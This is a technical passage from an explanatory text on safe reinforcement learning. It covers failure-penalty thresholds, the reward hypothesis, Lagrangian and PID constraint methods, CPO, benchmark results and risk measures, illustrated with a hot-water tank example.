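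In the hot-water tank, where every reward is a cost, this effect dominates. Suppose again that failure ends the run, that full power costs €2 an hour, and that a tank outside the kernel goes cold within three hours. With γ = 0.99, failure saves up to about €85 of future fuel, and the sufficient penalty is about €90. With γ = 0.9, the saving is up to about €10, and the sufficient penalty is about €17.

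The penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues computed the threshold for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was one point for holding the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance at any speed, the threshold rose to 111, because a satellite that was bound to crash could still collect points on the way. When they subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the threshold was 136. Rewards outside the kernel and deductions inside it, such as the tank's margin term, therefore both raise the penalty needed.

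Penalizing a doomed system as early as possible also helps. Penalizing the robot for going over the edge works better than penalizing it for hitting the floor. For the tank, this means penalizing the policy when the water is below 53 °C at 6:00, rather than when it falls below 45 °C an hour or two later. But to do this, the designer must know where the boundary of the kernel lies.

### Using the bound in a learning algorithm

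Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a similar bound for a penalty *C* that the learner pays at every step after a failure, forever. If an unsafe action leads to failure within *H* steps, it is enough that:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and *H* = 10, *C* must exceed 0.106 at γ = 0.99 and 1,023 at γ = 0.5. These are equivalent to single penalties of 10.6 and 2,046 at the moment of failure. The earlier figures of 12.7 and 4,095 are higher because Massiani and colleagues allow for one more step before the failure and for a final reward in the failed state. At γ = 0.5, one step of delay doubles the required penalty.

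*H* often has a physical meaning. A car that cannot avoid an obstacle will hit it within the time it would need to stop, so a controller that looks that far ahead can predict every collision. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm learns several models of the system from data and uses them to simulate ten steps ahead. It recalculates *C* as it encounters higher and lower rewards.

Their safety theorem for learned models requires a model whose set of predicted next states always includes the true one, and a learner that assumes the worst of those states will occur. In their experiments, they averaged over the models instead, because assuming the worst made the learner too cautious to explore. The theorem therefore does not cover the program they tested. On four simulated walking and running robots, the program achieved returns similar to those of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer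 violations.

Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, used the same bound without a model of the system. A neural network estimates the probability of failure, and the algorithm reduces the reward for actions estimated to be risky. They report considerably fewer violations than with six other methods in seven simulated robot tasks, with similar or higher returns.

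### When failure is always possible

Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with disturbances, as long as the controller can withstand every disturbance from some set of states. If no such states exist, as with the tank and its rare surges in demand, they expect penalizing failure to make the policy worse at its task.

*Viability of Future Actions* deals with a milder case, noise in the controller's own actions. It combines a failure penalty with *entropy regularization*, an added reward for choosing actions randomly. This favours states that leave many safe actions open. If the penalty is above some finite threshold, the resulting policy's most probable action is the same as in a version of the problem that forbids failure. In tests, such policies stayed safe under stronger noise than was present in training.

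If no policy can rule out failure, the designer can still ask for the lowest possible probability of it. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, call a policy safe if it achieves this minimum from every state. They consider tasks without discounting that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. An optimal policy is safe in this sense if the penalty for ending in an unsafe state exceeds what they call the Minmax penalty:

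$$p_{\text{minmax}} = (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

(If the worst ordinary reward is a larger loss than this, the penalty must exceed that loss instead.) The *diameter* D is the longest expected time to the end of the task, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The *controllability* C (not the penalty *C* above) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, there is a state from which their chances of ending safely differ by at least C.

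This is the exchange-rate calculation in reverse. A policy that takes a risk can gain at most about (R<sub>max</sub> − R<sub>min</sub>) × D in ordinary rewards, but it also raises the probability of failure by at least C, which lowers its expected reward by at least C times the penalty. If ordinary rewards vary by up to one point per step, the diameter D is 20 and control is full (C = 1), the penalty has to exceed 20. If the policies differ by only a tenth in their chances of ending safely (C = 0.1), it has to exceed 200.

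*ROSARL* overstates the converse when it claims that with any smaller penalty the optimal policy is unsafe, whatever the other rewards are. If the safe route to the goal is also the shortest, the best policy takes it without any penalty.

A designer can rarely calculate D and C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the learner estimate the penalty from the difference between the highest and lowest returns it currently expects. In a small grid world with a lava square, the learned penalty grew as they made the learner's moves more random. They also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards. The robot failed far less often with their method than with a standard algorithm or two algorithms that train under a constraint, but its returns were lower.

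Like the logic-based rewards described earlier, such a penalty puts safety before everything else, however much fuel that takes.

### Why not choose an enormous penalty?

A designer who cannot calculate the threshold could choose a very large penalty, since any penalty above the threshold is enough in theory, but this makes learning harder in practice. In the lava grid world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, while large ones made the learner take longer to settle on a policy.

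Massiani and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the smallest sufficient penalty. One is that a larger penalty can lead to poor exploration, as with the car that learns to stay parked.

The other problem is numerical. With γ = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the task is worth at most 2 points, while the sufficient penalty in the table is 4,095. A neural network that estimates returns to within 0.1% of the penalty can be off by 4 points, twice the most the task can be worth, so its estimates can hardly distinguish a good safe policy from a bad one. With γ = 0.99, the task can be worth up to 100 points and the penalty is 12.7, so the problem does not arise.

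The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which training rarely finds. Massiani and colleagues note that their analysis does not hold for neural networks, because changing a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. A large penalty outside the kernel can therefore distort the estimates inside it. They leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough for neural networks.

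### When the designer accepts some risk

So far the aim has been to avoid failure altogether or to make it as unlikely as possible. Many designers would accept a small risk of failure in return for better performance, but Massiani and colleagues constructed an example in which no penalty, not even a moderate one, achieves this trade-off.

A controller chooses once between staying, which earns nothing, and leaving, which earns one point but causes a failure one step later. With γ = 0.1, leaving has a discounted risk of 0.1. The designer allows a risk of at most 0.01, so the best policy within the limit is to leave with probability 0.1. If θ is the probability of leaving and *p* is the penalty, the expected return is θ(1 − 0.1*p*).

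| Penalty *p* | Expected return | Best choice of θ | Discounted risk (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 θ | 1 (always leave) | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | any value from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 0.1 |
| 11 | −0.1 θ | 0 (never leave) | 0 |

If the penalty is below 10, the controller exceeds the risk limit tenfold, and if it is above 10, the controller gives up a gain that the designer would have allowed. At exactly 10, all policies are equally good, so the reward does not steer training toward the right one. The critical penalty does not depend on the limit and would still be 10 if the designer had allowed a risk of 0.05.

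The same thing can happen with the tank. Suppose a cautious heating plan never fails, while a thrifty one saves €5 a day but fails on 0.5% of days. If the designer allows failures on 0.25% of days, the best solution is to use the thrifty plan on half of all days, chosen at random. The break-even penalty is €1,000, as before. With a lower penalty, it is best to use the thrifty plan every day, and with a higher one, the cautious plan every day. At exactly €1,000, all mixtures are equally good.

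A limit of zero is different because it can be applied to each action separately. The designer can delete every action that leaves the kernel and solve what remains as an ordinary problem. An ideal safety filter does the same from outside. A limit above zero applies to the total risk across all states, so whether the policy can take a risk in one state depends on how much risk it takes in the others.

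### Why the right multiplier is not enough

In constrained optimization, the critical penalty of 10 is called the optimal *Lagrange multiplier*, the weight that correctly balances the constraint against the reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post (Szepesvári, 2020), explains why we can't solve every constrained MDP by finding the optimal multiplier, adding the weighted cost to the reward, and solving the resulting ordinary MDP.

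Every ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. In some constrained MDPs, however, every deterministic policy is worse than the best random one. Solving the ordinary MDP with the combined reward can therefore return a policy that does not solve the constrained problem. The best constrained policy maximises the combined reward, but infinitely many other policies do too.

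Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins equally often whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can change his strategy and beat her. She can prevent this only by also playing each move a third of the time. Fixing the multiplier is like fixing Bob's strategy, which leaves Alice no reason to prefer that even mix.

The best policy can also depend on how often the system starts in each state. In Szepesvári's example, the system starts in a left or a right state, and moving from left to right earns a reward but uses up some of the constraint's budget. Starting on the right adds to the budget. The best policy stays on the left a third of the time if 60% of runs start there, and three quarters of the time if 80% do. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, at least one policy is optimal for every mixture of starting states.

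With *n* constraints, some optimal policy randomizes in at most *n* states, so a tank with one limit needs random choices in at most one situation. Even so, Szepesvári notes that engineers may find random choices hard to justify, for example in a self-driving car. Ruling them out makes the problem much harder to solve. When random policies are allowed, a constrained MDP is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

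### Can a single reward express every goal?

These results bear on a broader dispute over Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the idea that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues appeal to it when they argue that designers should look for a better reward instead of adding a separate cost. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints of this kind.

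Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find the exact conditions under which it is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their five conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
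- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition concerns time. If the same step comes before two different histories, the difference in value between them either stays the same or shrinks by a factor that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward and discount factor reproduce them. The reward depends only on the latest step, while the discount factor can vary from step to step. They also formalized the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

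They show that constrained MDPs can violate independence and continuity. The tank's two plans illustrate both. When failures are limited to 0.25% of days, the designer prefers the cautious plan to the thrifty one, which fails too often. Mixing each plan half and half with the cautious plan leaves the cautious plan unchanged, but turns the thrifty plan into one that fails on exactly 0.25% of days and saves €2.50 a day on average. The designer now prefers this mixture to the cautious plan, and that reversal violates independence.

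For continuity, the best option is the half-and-half mixture, the middle one is the cautious plan and the worst is the thrifty plan. The half-and-half mixture ranks above the cautious plan, but adding even a little more of the thrifty plan breaks the limit and puts the result below it. So no mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the cautious plan.

One can take this as an argument against the reward hypothesis or against the limit. If a designer would accept a failure rate of 0.26% for a large enough saving, the strict limit doesn't match what they want, and a penalty per failure describes it better. If a rule forbids exceeding 0.25% whatever the saving, no single reward can express the goal.

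Risk aversion causes a different problem. Bowling and colleagues consider a learner that first receives 0 or 1 point at random and then chooses between 0 and 1 point. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 points with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of exactly 1. If the designer subtracts more than two points per unit of variance, the second strategy is better, but the policy has to remember the first result, which violates the fifth condition. Including the first result in the state solves the problem, just as the tank's state had to include the previous burner setting.

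### Goals that include how to rank imperfect policies

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They prove limits on when Markovian rewards can express three kinds of task.

With several objectives, a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking amounts to a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. A single reward therefore cannot express "stay within the limit, then save as much fuel as possible", except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. It also cannot express a strict priority of one objective over another, or a ranking of policies by the objective each does worst on.

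Skalse and Abate illustrate risk with a choice between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists model this preference by applying a curved function, such as the square root, to the total. The square root gives 2.24 for the certain option and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward given step by step can produce such a curved total across all possible histories. If two rewards rank all histories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a constant and a scale factor.

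The third kind, which they call *modal* tasks, concerns what the controller could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the starting state". An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, but in general no single reward can do so in all environments.

Many safety margins are of this kind. Suppose the tank must always be able to last an hour without its burner. With a morning draw of 10 °C an hour, it must be at least 59 °C at 6:00, and the designer can penalize any lower temperature. In a building that draws 12 °C an hour, it must be at least 63 °C, so the same penalty would no longer match the requirement. Skalse and Abate argue that listing the right states for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments that the designer does not fully understand.

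How much these limits matter depends on the test. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if a task is just one desired deterministic policy, some reward always expresses it. They use the stricter test because training on complex problems rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training finds.

This also limits what the threshold for deterministic systems can guarantee. Suppose training produces two tank policies. One never fails but wastes €5 of fuel a day. The other wastes nothing but lets the tank go cold once a year. With a penalty of €1,000 per failure, the second scores better by €825 a year, ignoring discounting. The best policy overall may still be safe, but if training doesn't find it, the reward favours the policy that fails. The two-state example is a more serious objection, because there no fixed penalty makes even the best policy safe.

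### Letting the reward change

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) agree that a fixed reward is not always sufficient, but show that a changing one can be. They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The ordinary return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. In a *convex MDP*, the learner tries to minimise a convex function of the frequencies. This covers constrained MDPs, imitating an expert's behaviour, and visiting all states as evenly as possible.

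They prove that no fixed reward has the same optimal policies as some of these goals. As Szepesvári also argues, every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while the goal may require a randomized one.

Their solution is a game between two algorithms. In each round, one sets the reward based on how the learner has behaved so far, and the other uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy for that reward. The average of the policies converges to a solution of the original problem. With suitable algorithms, the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce the bound on the error tenfold.

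In the two-state example, suppose the penalty starts at 9.95, rises by 0.9 after each round in which the controller leaves, and falls by 0.1 after each round in which it stays. The controller leaves in the first round, raising the penalty to 10.85. It then stays for nine rounds, until the penalty is back at 9.95, and the cycle repeats. On average it leaves once in ten rounds, which is the probability of 0.1 that no fixed penalty could single out.

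The solution is the average over all rounds, not the policy from the last one. Zahavy and colleagues recover a single random policy from the averaged frequencies. A designer who kept only the controller from the final round would get one that either always leaves or never leaves.

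## Constraints whose weights are adjusted during training

The Lagrangian method adjusts a constraint's weight in proportion to how far the risk is above or below its limit. In the two-state example, the weight is the penalty, and it changed by ten times that difference. Leaving carries a discounted risk of 0.1, which is 0.09 above the limit, so the penalty rose. Staying carries no risk, which is 0.01 below the limit, so the penalty fell. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the method as perhaps the most commonly used algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning.

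### The update, step by step

The method combines the return *J*, the expected cost *J<sub>c</sub>* and the limit *d* in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,[\,J_c(\pi) - d\,]$$

Training adjusts the policy to raise *L* and the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, to lower it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a larger λ always lowers *L* further. Only a policy within the limit stops the multiplier from growing. The algorithm alternates between the two adjustments:

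1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Update the multiplier with a step size η: $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,[\,J_c(\pi_k) - d\,]\right)$
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to adjust the policy slightly, so that $J - \lambda_{k+1} J_c$ increases.
4. Go back to the first step.

Suppose the designer of the hot-water tank allows three hours a month below 45 °C, and the current policy produces five. If the weight is €20 per cold hour and η is 1, the weight rises by 5 − 3 = 2, to €22. Once the tank has fewer than three cold hours a month, the weight falls and training puts more emphasis on saving fuel.

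When η = 0, the multiplier keeps its starting value. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that this is the same as using a fixed penalty. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on walking robots, likewise writes both approaches as one reward formula, whose weights are either tuned beforehand or adapted during learning.

The multiplier still depends on the units of the reward. If the designer counts fuel in cents instead of euros, the right multiplier is a hundred times larger, and training takes much longer to reach it with the same η. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the constraint's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. With this correction, a simulated robot learned almost identically when they multiplied or divided its rewards by ten.

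### Why the weight overshoots

The multiplier update is integral control, because λ adds up all past deviations from the limit. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps growing, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, and λ has to fall for many rounds before training corrects that.

A simple model of the tank shows the effect. In the model, cold hours stay constant when the weight is €20. Each training round removes a quarter of a cold hour per month for every euro above €20 and adds a quarter for every euro below it. Starting from five cold hours, the plain update with η = 1 never settles. The last two columns give the results with a second term added to the weight, worth €2 for each hour by which the latest measurement exceeds the limit.

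| Round | Weight, plain update | Cold hours a month | Weight, with added term | Cold hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €20.0 | 5.0 | €20.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | €24.1 | 2.6 | €21.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | €20.5 | 1.0 | €19.1 | 2.7 |
| 9 | €15.9 | 3.2 | €19.8 | 3.1 |
| 12 | €19.1 | 5.1 | €20.1 | 3.0 |

The added term is proportional control. Stooke and colleagues also add a derivative term, which raises the weight while the cost is increasing, even if it is still below the limit. With Δ for the latest excess over the limit and *I* for the running sum of excesses, which never falls below zero, their PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule is:

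$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D \max(0,\ J_c - J_{c,\text{previous}})\right)$$

The integral term is still needed. With only a proportional term of €2 per hour, the tank's weight would stay at €20 only if the tank exceeded its limit by ten cold hours every month.

They tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, and receives a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches something it should avoid. A limit of 50 allows unsafe contact in 50 of the 1,000 steps in a run. With the plain Lagrangian method, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. Increasing the step size reduced the swings, but when it was too large, the weight jumped between extremes and the robots did worse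 at their tasks. The proportional term damped the swings across a wide range of step sizes while returns stayed high, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the harder tasks.

Proofs that the Lagrangian method converges usually assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many policies that break the limit before the multiplier is large enough to enforce it. These violations matter most if training takes place on real equipment.

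The running sum also causes a problem when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe, because it is already huge by the time the policy improves. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average of recent excesses, which cannot build up in this way. But the average returns to zero once the policy meets the limit, and so does the weight. A policy that needs a positive weight to stay within the limit will therefore settle slightly above it.

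### Constrained Policy Optimization

An earlier algorithm, CPO, was designed to keep every policy close to the limit during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first general-purpose method for neural networks to guarantee this. At each update, CPO considers only policies that behave much like the current one. Among those whose predicted cost is within the limit, it looks for the one with the highest predicted return. It calculates the weight on the cost afresh each time, rather than carrying a multiplier over from the previous update.

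Predictions based on the old policy's data become less reliable as the new policy departs from it. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting violation:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here δ is the largest permitted difference between the two policies, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted cost of only 100, so here the bound rules out nothing. A stricter version of the update guarantees that every policy meets the limit, but Achiam and colleagues found that its steps would be too small to be practical.

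CPO is still a common baseline, including for safety filters, but it did poorly in Safety Gym compared with the simpler Lagrangian methods. Joshua Achiam co-wrote the papers that introduced CPO, Safety Gym and the later PID method.

### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their simplest example asks for an angle between 0° and 90° with the smallest possible cosine, while the sine must not exceed a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°, where the cosine is 0.87. A designer who uses a fixed weight *c* would instead minimise cos *x* + *c* sin *x*:

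| Weight *c* | Score at 0° | Score at 30° | Score at 90° | Angle with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 90°, where the sine is twice the limit |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.9 | 90° |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.1 | 0°, where the sine is zero |

No weight makes 30° the best angle, not even 0.58, the correct Lagrange multiplier, because the best angle for any weight is at one end of the range. The plain Lagrangian method doesn't settle on 30° either, for the same reason. With a proportional term and enough damping, the method found the right angle at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tried.

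The example resembles the tank's cautious and thrifty plans, except that the tank's designer could mix the plans at random, and the limit applied to the average. If that were allowed here, an even mix of 0° and 90° would have an average sine and an average cosine of 0.5, which beats 30°. The example therefore applies when the designer needs one definite solution.

Whether a penalty works also depends on what it penalizes. If the designer penalizes only the part of the sine above 0.5, with a weight of 2, the scores at 0°, 30° and 90° are 1, 0.87 and 1, and 30° wins with the lowest score. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. When the limit is zero, every failure exceeds it, so their example does not contradict the proof that a large enough failure penalty works in systems without randomness. With a limit of three cold hours a month, however, a reward given hour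 by hour cannot penalize only the excess, because nobody knows during the first cold hour whether there will be a fourth.

Ramirez and colleagues' second argument is that constrained methods take less tuning. They trained a classifier under a requirement to use at most half of its parameters. With a fixed penalty, they needed two training runs to bracket the right weight and five more to narrow it down by bisection. A constrained method can do the same job in one run. In another classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of that figure. The Lagrangian method, using the same 20 values as step sizes, did so with 15 of them. It reached an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the 70% target. Ramirez and colleagues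 concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable weight. Neither task involves control, but a control engineer who tunes a penalty by trial and error faces the same kind of search.

Their third argument is that constraints make designers more accountable. If the tank's designer raises the limit from three cold hours a month to six, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Lowering the penalty for a failure from €1,000 to €600 looks like routine tuning, but if the risky policy saves €5 a day, the cut raises the acceptable daily chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.83%.

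Ray and colleagues similarly argue for keeping the task and the safety requirement separate, because a cost for striking a person stays valid whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. They acknowledge that someone still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong.

Ramirez and colleagues qualify their claim by noting that penalties suit soft preferences and are simple and often adequate. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when it estimates the constraint from small batches of data. Damping helps but adds settings to tune. With either method, a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. One practical advantage of constrained training is that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that no policy can meet the limit.

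### Evidence from robots

Massiani and colleagues cite the Safety Gym benchmark as evidence for penalties, because penalty methods outperformed constrained algorithms such as CPO there. But the Lagrangian method adjusted the weights of those penalties during training. The result supports a simple way of enforcing a constraint over a complicated one, but does not show that penalties with fixed weights beat those with adaptive weights.

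Fixed penalties have a better record on real legged robots, and Massiani and colleagues list several examples. Their drawback is the engineering time they take. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) describe the usual process as designing many reward terms and then searching for suitable coefficients. They moved many requirements into constraints and trained controllers for several legged robots with different bodies, tuning only one reward coefficient. The controllers crossed difficult terrain in simulation and in the real world.

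Constraints can also be too strict for learning to begin. *CaT* (2024) compares ways to enforce them on a simulated four-legged robot. One method ended the run at the first violation, and the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so never receives useful feedback. Enforcing every constraint rigidly also failed. The method that worked turns a violation into a chance of losing all later rewards, and a real robot learned with it to cross an obstacle course. Choosing the constraints still required judgement, since requiring the body to stay level, for example, rules out climbing stairs.

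### Evidence from scheduling and power grids

Robot benchmarks rarely reveal how far a policy is from the best possible one. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, built nine industrial planning tasks for which conventional optimisation software can calculate the true optimum with every constraint enforced. They tested five constrained learning algorithms. The table gives their results for CPO and for a Lagrangian method built on the same underlying algorithm, with the cost of constraint violations in brackets:

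| Task | Best possible reward | Lagrangian method | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a power grid | −268 | −352 (0) | −313 (0) |
| Managing inventory | 11,266 | 7,198 (0) | 7,303 (0) |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,222 | −1,273 (20) | −1,284 (30) |
| Switching generators on and off | −197,258 | −218,334 (9) | −236,553 (6) |
| Batteries on a grid | −54,173 | −90,266 (0.02) | −95,198 (0.02) |
| Blending materials | 1,800 | 0.03 (190) | 0 (190) |
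| Production scheduling | 364 | −12 (71) | −31 (71) |
| Production scheduling, second version | 364 | −11 (71) | −37 (71) |

Ramanujam and colleagues count the first four tasks as reasonably solved, meaning that at least one algorithm came within 35% of the optimum with few violations. In the battery task, the policies stayed almost entirely within the limits, but their costs were about two-thirds above the optimum. In the last three tasks, the policies earned almost nothing and also broke the constraints. The researchers suspect that yes-or-no decisions and irregular sets of permissible actions are the cause.

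Adjusting a multiplier during training does not guarantee that the constraints are met either. Another Lagrangian method scored −19 on the grid expansion task, better than the true optimum of −268, but its violation cost was 689,140. The study also included P3O, which puts a fixed weight on the excess over the limit instead of adjusting a multiplier. In each of the first five tasks, P3O either earned less reward than the Lagrangian method in the table or violated the constraints more. None of the five algorithms added a fixed penalty for every violation to the reward, so the study does not show how that would compare.

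Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, trained controllers to reroute power by changing how a simulated grid is connected. They started from ACE, a method in which a language model suggests actions during training, and added a safety critic, a network that predicts future overloads and voltage violations. The figures show the percentage of time steps with at least one violation:

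| Grid and method | Line overloads | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| 36 buses, ACE | 1.38% | 2.46% |
| 36 buses, ACE with safety critic | 1.50% | 3.67% |
| 36 buses, full method | 0.82% | 1.44% |
| 118 buses, ACE | 0.85% | 6.79% |
| 118 buses, ACE with safety critic | 0.49% | 3.11% |
| 118 buses, full method | 0.42% | 1.73% |

The safety critic made the smaller grid less safe and the larger one safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic penalized some actions too heavily on the smaller grid. In the full method, a language model also proposes replacements for poor actions in the training data, and a simulator checks these replacements before the controller learns from them.

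Given the published formulas, it is hard to attribute any of these results to a constraint. The policy is penalized when the critic's prediction exceeds 1, but that prediction always lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty is always zero. The penalty's weight is also fixed, and the adjustable multiplier affects only how the networks learn to predict. If the program matches the description, the critic could have influenced the policy only indirectly, through the part of the network they share.

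### What a limit on the average still permits

Even a policy that meets its limit perfectly can be dangerous. An average limit of 0.1 cold hours a day, which permits the tank one cold hour on every tenth day (plan A), also permits a full 24 cold hours on one day in 240 (plan B):

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cold hours a day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of more than three cold hours in a day | 0 | 0.42% |
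| Average over the worst 1% of days | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Worst day | 1 hour | 24 hours |

Lowering the limit on the average would not help the designer tell the plans apart, but a *chance constraint* would. It caps the probability of a bad day, for example at 0.1% for days with more than three cold hours. It does not account for how bad those days are, so four cold hours count the same as 24. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst chosen fraction of outcomes, as in the third row. A CVaR limit of two hours for the worst 1% of days would allow plan A and rule out plan B.

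Rare losses are hard to estimate from samples. In 100 simulated days, plan B has a 66% chance of showing no cold hours, and would then look better than plan A. Even 1,000 days would contain only about four outages to learn from. The best policy may also depend on the cost already incurred that day, which makes the state larger. Avoiding rare losses usually lowers the average return too, as in García and Fernández's example, where the policy without the bad worst case earned one point less.

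CVaR still relies on the simulator to get the probabilities right. A *robust objective* drops that assumption and requires the policy to meet the limit under every model in a set $\mathcal{U}$, while maximising the return under the least favourable one:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_c(\pi, P) \le d$$

If the morning draw might cool the tank by 10 to 12 °C an hour, a policy that must never let the tank go cold has to heat it to 57 °C by 6:00 every morning, even when 53 °C would have been enough. A wider set of models gives more protection but requires more heat. Thomas and colleagues found that excessive caution can also hold back learning.

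Limits can also apply to each step instead of a whole run. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* explains why setting the limit for a whole run close to zero works badly. Over thousands of steps, almost any policy breaks such a limit, and the total does not show which action was at fault, so training often stalls or ends above the limit. But checking only the immediate cost of each action would miss delayed failures, such as leaving the tank's burner off at 5:00.

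They therefore limit the expected discounted cost of everything that follows an action, in every state the policy visits. With their limit of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur 100 steps after an action adds 0.37 to the action's expected cost, so the policy may not take it. The limit still applies to an average, so an action with a 10% chance of an immediate violation just passes. The policy also can't offset more risk in one state with less in another. In some states no action meets the limit, and a multiplier for such a state would grow without bound.

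Zhang and colleagues avoid that problem by returning to a fixed weight. They penalize only the predicted excess over the limit, and prove that this gives the same solution as the Lagrangian method if the weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. A weight of 5 worked across their six tasks, which ranged from balancing a pole to driving. But they found that training alone rarely produces a policy with no violations, so they added a second stage that corrects the policy's actions before the system carries them out.

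## How an external supervisor overrides a controller

A supervisor, unlike a constraint used in training, checks the policy's actions while the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a monitor plus a backup controller. Neither part depends on how the policy works, so engineers can verify the supervisor once and keep it when they retrain the policy. A supervisor can also oversee a human operator instead of a policy. In 2016, such a system pulled an F-16 out of a dive after its student pilot passed out.

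The main appeal of a supervisor is that it is easier to verify than a neural network controller. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it occurs at a rate of about one in a billion flight hours or lower, and Hobbs and colleagues write that neural networks are often too complex for rigorous safety guarantees. They still don't think a supervisor removes the need for some confidence in the policy itself.

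The main designs differ in when they intervene and by how much. To compare them, suppose a car is travelling at *v* = 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards an obstacle 40 m ahead, with no room to swerve. Its brakes can slow it at *a* = 5 m/s², so it needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 22.5 m to stop and has 17.5 m to spare.

### Switching to a trusted controller

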